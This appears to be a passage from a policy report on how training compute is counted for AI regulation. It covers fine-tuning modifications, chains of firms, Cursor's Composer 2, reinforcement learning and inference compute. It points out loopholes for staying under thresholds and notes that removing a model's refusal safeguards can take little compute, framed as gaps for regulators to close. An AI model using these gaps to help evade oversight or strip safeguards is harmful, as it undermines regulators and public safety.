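The fallback for S is 24 times lower than the ordinary limit. An outsider could train S on only about 280 billion tokens before reaching the fallback, compared with 6.7 trillion under the ordinary limit. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute went into the original, and a developer can make modification harder for its customers by keeping that figure secret.

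Customers who fine-tune a model through an API do not hold its weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so it may attribute such fine-tuning to the original provider.

**Why the limit is relative.** A modification usually means training on some amount of additional data, and the same data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would let an outsider train a 2-billion-parameter model on 67 trillion tokens, but T on only 0.67 trillion. With a relative limit, the number of parameters cancels out:

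6 × N × D_new > ⅓ × 6 × N × D_original, so D_new > ⅓ × D_original

The rule therefore in effect limits the amount of training data. An outsider who updates all the weights reaches the limit by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the outsider freezes the original weights and trains only a small added component, each token takes about 4N operations instead of 6N, so the limit allows about 50% more tokens.

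Whether a modifier passes the limit still depends on how much data the original run used. Two small models in the Commission's annex were trained on 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. An outsider who trains each on another 2 trillion tokens passes the first model's limit of 1.1 trillion but not the second's limit of 12 trillion. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, but it presents no measurements showing that smaller modifications change a model only slightly.

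Counting more of the original developer's compute also raises the limit for outsiders, which makes them less likely to become providers. If S learned from T's full probabilities and the Commission counts T's forward passes, S has a cumulative total of 1.04 × 10^25 and systemic-risk status. The limit is then about 3.5 × 10^24, more than four times what it would otherwise be.

A modifier who passes the limit becomes a provider, but its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the new data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties for such models, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen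 so large a change.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the one-third threshold is high and that most fine-tuning will not reach it. For very large models, it is higher than the systemic-risk threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider can add up to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider under the rule. At the 2024 prices used earlier, that would cost about $9 million.

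The rule can also let a model cross the EU threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the outsider does not become a provider because the modification used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider's model is still at 9 × 10^24. If the original provider had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The third is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but the modifier could not tell this from the compute figures.

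### Three firms in a row

The gap grows when several firms train a model in turn. Suppose one firm trains S further and publishes the result, a second firm trains that version, and a third trains the second firm's version. Each uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit of 8 × 10^23, but together they add 1.5 × 10^24, or 62.5% of S's original training compute.

The Commission does not define the "original model" for such a chain. The third firm could compare its work with S or with the model it received. It could also count all the training done since S as the modification.

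| | Total after training | Limit if S is the original | Limit if the received model is the original | All additions since S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 2.9 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Second firm | 3.4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Third firm | 3.9 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.13 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

If each firm counts only its own work, none of them becomes a provider. The most lenient reading compares that work with the training compute of the model the firm received, because the limit then rises at each step. Starting from S, five firms that each added exactly a third of the received model's compute would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, without any of them passing the limit. If each firm's work were compared with S instead, it would take ten firms to pass the threshold.

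The wording of the guidelines gives some support to treating S as the original, because the Commission refers to "the provider of the original model" and the first two firms are not providers. The meaning of "the modification" is less clear. It could be only the third firm's training or the whole difference between its model and S. The second meaning fits the purpose of the rule better, since the Commission wants to know how far a model has changed, and S's documentation does not cover any of the three rounds of training.

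Under that reading, the second firm becomes the provider because its work brings the additions to 10^24 FLOP. It did only half the training, but its duties cover only its own modification, unless S had systemic risk. The count could then start again from the second firm's model. The third firm's original model would be that one, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the third firm would again be below the limit.

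The second firm can apply this rule only if it knows how much compute the first firm used. A simple fix would be for every modifier to publish, alongside the weights, its own FLOP and the total since the last model that had a provider. Without that total, a later firm could at least measure how much its model's behavior differs from that of S, provided S is still available.

The original provider could not exploit the gap by splitting one project among contractors, since work done on its behalf counts as its own. Casper and colleagues similarly treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot divide up the training by passing along published checkpoints. Neither rule covers unrelated firms, which could easily produce a long chain without trying to avoid any rule.

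California and New York set a single threshold of 10^26 operations for the original run and later modifications. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the model appears to pass that threshold. SB 53 places its duties on companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording fits less well when neither company used 10^26 operations itself than when the original developer's model was already above the threshold.

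### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications were likely to exceed a third of the original compute. By March 2026, one prominent model had far exceeded that share. Cursor, a US company that makes a code editor, released Composer 2, a programming model, and users found signs that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed this in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, and said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

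By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used to train the base model, or nine times the Commission's limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens at first and up to 256,000 later. After a short round of fine-tuning on programming tasks, it used large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks.

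To check whether the first stage helped the second, Cursor ran a smaller experiment. It gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning, so the continued pre-training did more than add facts about code to a finished model.

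Cursor gave shares of compute instead of FLOP, but these can be roughly converted. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog. If K2 had the same number of active parameters, its training would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Moonshot seems to have used about as much compute to turn Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 as it had used to train K2, for a total of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. When Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, it published a chart of where the compute had come from. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes the chart as giving 85% to Cursor's own training and 7.5% each to K2 and K2.5. Because Moonshot trained both Kimi models, the Commission's lifecycle view could count them as one model. If another company had trained K2.5 from K2, it would have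 used about three times the one-third limit.

| | Share from Moonshot | Share from Cursor | Cursor's training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 75% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

These totals are rough. Cursor may have calculated its shares from chip time, and chips usually achieve lower utilisation when a model generates text, as it does during reinforcement learning. If Cursor's chips ran at half of Moonshot's utilisation, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, still more than four times the limit for a modification, and the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

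On either figure, Composer 2's total compute is above the EU threshold for systemic risk, while its base model's is below it. But the presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models, and Cursor describes Composer 2 as a specialised model for software engineering. Cursor could argue that the model is too narrow to be general-purpose. The Commission could reply that writing code, searching the web, planning projects and answering questions are a fairly wide range of tasks.

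The relationship between Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 is also unclear under the lifecycle view. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that both start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The Commission begins a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, which Cursor did not do. If the lifecycle begins instead with Cursor's own training, the two models could be separate modifications of K2.5 or two versions of one Cursor model.

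A change of ownership can complicate this further. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). If Cursor had independently modified a Grok model before then, it would have been an outsider with its own one-third limit. The same work done now would count as the original developer's, even if it produced identical weights.

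### Should an open base count?

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for free open models under which a modifier would count only its own training. This is a reasonable way to measure what the modifier added, but a poor way to estimate what the finished model can do. For example, Composer 2's abilities depend on Moonshot's 6 × 10^24 FLOP as well as Cursor's own compute.

The exemption might not cover Cursor. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under "an authorized commercial partnership". Casper and colleagues would count what a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships. The exemption does not clearly address a case like Cursor's, in which a developer uses weights that anyone could download but does so under a business arrangement.

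The exemption also restarts the count whenever a firm publishes its weights. If all the models in the chain from S are open, the third firm counts 5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.9 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues' six-month exception would not change this, because it covers only a developer's own releases.

A developer could also gain from the exemption by waiting. Suppose S's developer publishes S, waits seven months and then trains it with another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With a six-month period, the developer would report only 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The Commission would count 1.04 × 10^25, because the same provider has continued to develop the same model. The lifecycle view closes this loophole for a developer's own models, however long the developer waits.

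### A fixed second threshold

California's legislature passed a different rule for modified models in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these would have created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

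For a base model of just over 10^26 operations, this second threshold is slightly stricter than the Commission's one-third threshold. It becomes much stricter as base models grow, and at 10^27 operations an outsider would reach it by adding 3% to the original compute. This makes sense if risk depends on how capable the base model is, because a small change to a very capable model may matter more than a large change to a weak one. Modifiers would also need to know only whether the original model was covered, not how much compute it took.

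The bill would still have applied to versions fine-tuned with less compute. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that these versions counted as derivatives of the covered model, and that the bill would have prohibited releasing a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The chain problem remained, since three unrelated firms could each add 2 × 10^25 operations without creating a new covered model, but each version would have been subject to that prohibition.

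### Recognising a new model by its behaviour

The Commission ultimately wants to know how much a modification changes a model, whereas compute measures the effort behind the modification. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change directly. Like its companion study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the paper does not represent the Commission's position.

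Their preferred method tests both versions and gives each a capability level in four cognitive domains. The distance between the models is then the sum of the differences:

distance = Σ |original level − modified level|

If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the modified version counts as a new model, or at least meets one condition for being new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures of distance because, with it, successive changes add up when they go in the same direction or affect different domains.

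Suppose each firm in the chain from S raises a different domain by 0.4 points and the limit is 1 point. Adding the differences puts the third firm's model 1.2 points from S, so it counts as new. The usual straight-line distance would be 0.69 and the largest single difference 0.4, both below the limit. But if the third firm compared its model only with the one it received, the sum would also be 0.4. A behavioural test therefore still needs a rule about which model is the original. Its practical advantage over counting compute is that the third firm can test S and its own model without records from the firms in between.

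The four domains are broad, which suits the question of whether a model is general-purpose but may hide a narrow and dangerous change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its tendencies, and hence its risks, change. They also describe a second method, which compares the two models' answers to individual questions and adjusts for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

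If the models agree at a rate of 0.8 where chance would give 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions, which is a drawback for a general test but useful to a regulator checking one domain, such as biology or computer security.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a limit for either method, because they consider that a policy decision. They accept that extensive testing may be moderately burdensome, and suggest using compute, cost or the amount of data instead once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. In these experiments, a regulator would apply a common fine-tuning method in varying amounts to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. The results could show whether a third of the original compute is anywhere near the right limit.

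#### Small modifications with large effects

A single compute limit may not work, wherever it is set. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning with about 2% of a small model's original compute raised its score by about half. For S, 2% is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the one-third limit. The gain was in a narrow subject and the fine-tuning data was unusually good, so most modifications of that size probably change a model less. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that modest further training can substantially alter a highly capable model, and give this as one reason regulators might want a second threshold like SB 1047's.

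Removing an ability or a safeguard may take even less compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them. S's original developer used 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. An outsider who trained S on the same amount of data to undo this would use 3% of the limit, and might well succeed with far less. Storing the weights with fewer digits can also change how a model behaves, and it requires no training.

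Lowering the limit to 2% would cover the mathematics example, but it would also turn many ordinary fine-tuners into providers, which the Commission wants to avoid. A better approach would be to keep a compute limit for documentation duties, count all additions since the last provider's model, and use a short behavioural test for safeguards. For a model with systemic risk, the original provider could publish a set of harmless test questions that reveal whether the model still refuses what it should. An outsider could run S's modified version on 10,000 such questions, with 500-token answers, for about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute for even a small fine-tuning run. The Commission would also need some unpublished questions, because a determined modifier could train the model to pass the published ones.

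## Reinforcement learning and computation spent when a model answers

Fine-tuning often uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the text it learns from, so training includes a lot of inference (the forward passes a model makes to generate text). Inference continues after release, and more of it often improves a model's answers. Most counting conventions include inference during training but not after release, even if the operations are identical.

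### What a reinforcement learning step costs

In each step, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. The developer scores them, for example by comparing final answers with known solutions or by running the model's code. Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries the next batch. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 such steps, each with 64 problems and eight rollouts per problem, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. That makes about 46,000 rollouts.

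For a model with N parameters, the compute is roughly

reinforcement learning compute = 2 × N × tokens generated + 6 × N × tokens used in updates

Suppose S generates 5 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and its developer trains it on a tenth of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the training updates take 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Together they add 11% to S's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

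If S trained once on everything it wrote, the updates would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as much as the rollouts. Generation takes more compute than the updates whenever the developer trains on less than a third of the tokens it generates. One reason to discard rollouts is that many methods compare each attempt with the average score for the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

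Generation also uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, S's reinforcement learning would take 22% as much chip time as its pre-training, although it takes 11% as many operations. Reinforcement learning will therefore look larger if a developer reports the split in chip-hours rather than in FLOP.

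AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, provides the strongest case for counting rollouts. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search algorithm explored thousands of possible continuations to find a better one. Training then moved the network's suggestions towards the moves the search selected. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose a move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training updates would include just 0.2% of the total.

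Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the positions depended on the network's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model. The European Commission's rule gives the same result for S if the developer keeps the rollouts private. Rollouts are synthetic data, so the compute for all 5 trillion tokens, including the discarded ones, would then count towards the 10^25 threshold.

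For ordinary general-purpose models, however, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it does not say whether rollouts qualify. This could matter for downstream modifiers. Suppose an outsider has S generate 20 trillion tokens and trains it on 2 trillion of them. The updates take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the one-third limit of 8 × 10^23, but including the rollouts brings the total to 1.04 × 10^24, which exceeds the limit. Erben and colleagues use almost the same wording and take it to include AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which seems the better reading.

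Whether to count rollouts would matter more if post-training had its own limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international agreement that would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. S's reinforcement learning would exceed that limit only if its rollouts were counted.

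### Reward models and other helpers

Checking a number or running a short program takes very little compute. For tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing an essay, developers often use a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. Some methods also use a value function, a model that predicts the final score of an unfinished attempt.

If a reward model of S's size processes all 5 trillion tokens, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as S used to generate them. A reward model of T's size would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as S's pre-training. As with graded synthetic data, the Commission exempts the compute used to train reward models, but probably not the compute used to run them.

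Erben and colleagues treat these helpers like teachers in distillation, so they would count a helper's training only if it learns alongside the main model. A value function usually does, because it learns from the main model's latest rollouts while the main model learns from its predictions. A value function as large as S, trained on the same 500 billion tokens, would add 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Commission's exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". In AlphaGo Zero, a single network both suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, so the exemption, taken literally, might cover part of that network's own training. The rule that all direct parameter updates count should probably take precedence, as with the similar phrase about distillation.

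**The calculation for Tülu 405B.** Erben and colleagues work through a real case, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers without a separate reward model:

1. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts, some from other models and some from the model itself.
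2. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the developers formed pairs of a better and a worse one.
3. A fixed copy of the model calculated how likely it was to give each answer.
4. Training raised the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones, using the fixed copy as the baseline.

The fixed copy takes two operations per parameter and token, and the training takes six. With about 150 million tokens, this comes to

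8 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one eighty-thousandth of the base model's training compute, although the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would in principle count the compute used to run the fixed copy, because the copy's probabilities are useful only for training this model, but the amount is far too small to need tracking.

They would not count the compute for writing and grading the answers, which other developers could reuse. But some of the answers came from the model itself, as rollouts do. If S's developer generated all 5 trillion tokens before the first update and stored them, it could argue that they were reusable data and leave out 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would probably learn less from attempts by an outdated version of itself, so developers would have less reason to use this loophole. A clearer rule would count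 the compute for any text a model writes for its own training, whether or not the developer stores it first.

### How much of the total is reinforcement learning

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains. Developers have since scaled it up quickly, but few publish the amounts.

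| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP | Less than 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 FLOP | Less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20% |
| Grok 4 | About 10^26 FLOP | Roughly equal |
| Composer 1.5 | Not disclosed | More than 100% |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for the first three models in May 2025. The figure for R1 assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens and training once on all of them would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek trained on a tenth of them, the share would be about 6% instead of 20%.

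*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the figures for xAI's Grok 4, which are based on reports rather than detailed records. The last row is Cursor's own statement, reported in Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model.

OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean reinforcement learning compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5. Heim and Koessler's proposal to stop counting at the end of pre-training would therefore give all three models the same total. It would also leave out about half of Grok 4's training compute.

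Epoch AI expected that compute for reinforcement learning could match that of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. If the reports about Grok 4 are right, xAI's reinforcement learning reached that scale in two months.

A small share does not show that a model needed little reinforcement learning. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was first trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Both could start from skills that other developers had already used compute to develop, much like the distilled Qwen3 model described earlier.

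### Better answers from the same weights

After release, S uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Making 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 4 × 10^16 FLOP, a thousand times as much, but S's training compute would still be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The extra tokens can improve an answer in several ways. In a long chain of reasoning, the model breaks a problem into steps and can notice its own mistakes. With repeated sampling, it makes separate attempts and a checker picks one. If S solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

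1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

But this helps only if the checker can identify the right answer. A simple vote among the attempts would usually fail because the correct answer would appear only about twice.

Search extends the most promising partial solutions, as AlphaGo Zero did with moves. Several copies of the model can also work as a team of agents, dividing up a project, using tools and checking each other's work. Twenty copies of S that each write 5 million tokens use 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than two millionths of S's training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

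### How much training can inference replace?

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could typically cut training compute tenfold and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes this rule of thumb with the warning that the rate varies a lot between techniques and domains.

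A developer can also make the opposite exchange, training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal if only training compute mattered, so that each answer takes less compute. S, with 20 billion parameters, is such a model. By a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, its training compute would best suit a model with about 140 billion parameters, which would need about seven times as much compute to generate each token.

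Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew on Villalobos and Atkinson's work and similarly estimated that ten times the inference compute can help as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Extra inference compute helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with long tasks that people solve step by step. At this rate, S with ten times its usual inference compute would perform like a model trained with 7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

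Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange on newer models by grouping public test results by training compute and tokens generated. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models with about 10^25 FLOP of training needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while models with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

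The difference in FLOP may be smaller still, since models with less training compute usually have fewer parameters. If the weaker model had a third as many parameters, 14 times the tokens would take less than five times the compute. The comparison is also rough because it mixes models from different developers, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, and the larger had used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, so extra inference seems least able to replace training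 on the hardest tasks.

Ord warns that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla's rate implies a similar figure. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 14 to 25 times as many tokens, a thousandfold cut requires about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many.

But Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising long before that, for models from every period. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute also scored higher. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly describes the exchange as often useful over a range of a few orders of magnitude. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but notes that developers keep finding ways to delay them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla's data also did not cover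 repeated sampling with a checker, which might raise the maximum scores on mathematics and code.

Increasing reinforcement learning compute may improve a model less than increasing inference compute by the same factor. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate comes largely from charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition, where 100 times the inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

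Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts contain few points, and better algorithms can more than double the gain from the same increase in reinforcement learning. Compute spent on reinforcement learning and compute spent on answering also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well.

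Any exchange rate between training compute and compute spent answering will quickly go out of date. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Ruiloba Portilla's median for another set of tests is a factor of 73 a year, so the speed of the decline is also uncertain.

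### Should deployment compute count?

Erben and colleagues leave deployment compute out of their thresholds for developers because other people use these techniques after the model's release. Recital 111 also covers only activities before deployment. But developers also influence how much compute is used in deployment, because they train models to reason at length and decide how much reasoning to offer. OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most inference.

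Adding deployment compute to the training total would not work. The 100 long attempts take 4 × 10^16 FLOP, too little to change S's rounded training total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, even if they made the difference between failure and success. Counting all customers' use would add too much. If S's customers generate a trillion tokens a day, they use as much compute in 60 days as S's training took, so the total would measure S's popularity rather than its capabilities.

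Ord argues that inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and capability but does not make thresholds useless, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. Caparelli Piochi also criticises governance that focuses on training in *The Inference Gap*. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Such models might be covered from 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, and others from 10^26. S would then be covered if it had learned to reason at length. Ord concedes that this would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut, and nearly every new language model might soon qualify for the lower threshold.

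Ruiloba Portilla would keep training thresholds but adjust them for the gains that inference can add. If a regulator wants to cover models that perform like those trained today with 10^25 FLOP, and expects users to spend 14 to 25 times the usual number of tokens, the measured rate suggests a threshold closer to 10^24 FLOP. The right figure would depend on the task and would soon be out of date.

Another option is to test models with a large, stated inference budget. Ord notes that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models are already expected to take inference compute into account under the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, while California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

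Testing at a high budget can take little compute compared with training. If S makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 1,000 tasks, it uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.002% of its training compute. The developer could report scores for one, ten and 100 attempts. If the score is still rising at 100, S has not reached its limit in the test, and the regulator could ask for a larger budget.

The budget should reflect what a determined user could afford, not what a typical customer uses. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous task might use 100,000 times as much compute as an ordinary answer takes. For S, that is 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would cost about $3 at the 2024 training prices used earlier, and perhaps several times that because generation has lower hardware utilisation. A company that runs S on its own servers can limit such use until the weights are public.

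Testing a model at a stated inference budget therefore seems a better way to account for deployment compute than adding it to training compute. Training compute can still determine which models to test first, provided the threshold is low enough to include models that improve a lot with more inference compute.

### When answers become training data

Inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers, counts as training compute when a developer trains a model on those answers. Ord describes a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses a lot of inference to produce better answers than it normally could, and the developer trains a new version to give such answers directly. That version then uses more inference to produce still better answers.

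AlphaGo Zero improved in this way over 40 days and 29 million games. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The final network still played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055, because training had built part of the benefit of search into its weights.

It is less clear how far the cycle can take language models. Many language tasks lack the exact measure of success that Go has, and Ord cautions that the gains may stop after a few rounds. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. Ruiloba Portilla finds that cheaper inference and smaller models have made the cycle more practical, but public data can't show whether developers are completing it.

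Suppose S makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 10 million problems, and its developer trains it on the best attempt at each. Generation takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training only 1.2 × 10^22. If the data stays private, the Commission would count both, and S would pass the EU threshold in the nineteenth round of this process. Erben and colleagues would probably also count both, as long as S learns from its own current attempts. If the developer stored the answers and trained a different model on them, Erben and colleagues would treat the answers as reusable synthetic data and count only the training.

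The Commission's rule fits poorly when the answers were originally written for customers. Suppose S's developer has permission to train on 60 days of its customers' conversations and keeps the best 1% of the answers. Because the rule includes discarded data, a literal reading would add all 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP that S used to serve those customers, doubling its total. But S would have generated those answers anyway, and most were not generated for training. It would be more sensible to count the answers the developer kept, which took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and to count discarded answers only if the developer generated them for training.

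## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

Most of the totals calculated for student S depend on details that only its developer knows, such as T's size, how many tokens T processed and how much text the developer discarded. For real models, regulators can obtain many of these details, but the public sees few of them.

### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Erben and colleagues note that it must cover training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, includes a documentation form with entries for the amount of compute and the method of estimating it. Providers give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models,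 only when the office asks for it.

Providers have to report unprompted only for the 10^25 threshold, when they must notify the Commission within two weeks and include evidence of the total. Erben and colleagues propose that a provider notify the Commission after committing chips to the main run but before starting it, usually a few days to two weeks before the start. By then the provider knows its chips, expected utilisation, model size and amount of training data, and the Commission can repeat the calculation if it receives all of these. A developer planning to distil S from T's full probabilities could work out the 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in advance, since it knows T's size and the number of tokens. A model that passes the threshold through years of updates has no such moment before a main run. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify the Commission when it commits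 to a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period.

Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The summary must identify the models that generated the provider's synthetic data.

| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and how the provider estimated it | No duty to publish | Not on the Commission's list | On request, or by notification above 10^25 |
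| Architecture and number of parameters | No duty to publish | Yes | On request |
| Sources of training data | Summary, including generators of synthetic data | Type, origin and selection | On request, in more detail |

The middle column follows the European Commission's FAQ. An outsider who wants to train S further needs S's training compute to apply the one-third rule, but S's provider doesn't have to include it in the documentation for other companies. The outsider learns the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

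A provider is exempt from keeping the technical documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and earns no money from the licence, unless the model has systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. If S's developer released S this way and counted 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have no routine duty to document that figure. But the exemption depends on whether the model has systemic risk, which can depend on whether the total includes T's forward passes. The provider makes that decision first, and the Commission may never see the calculation unless it uses its general power to request information.

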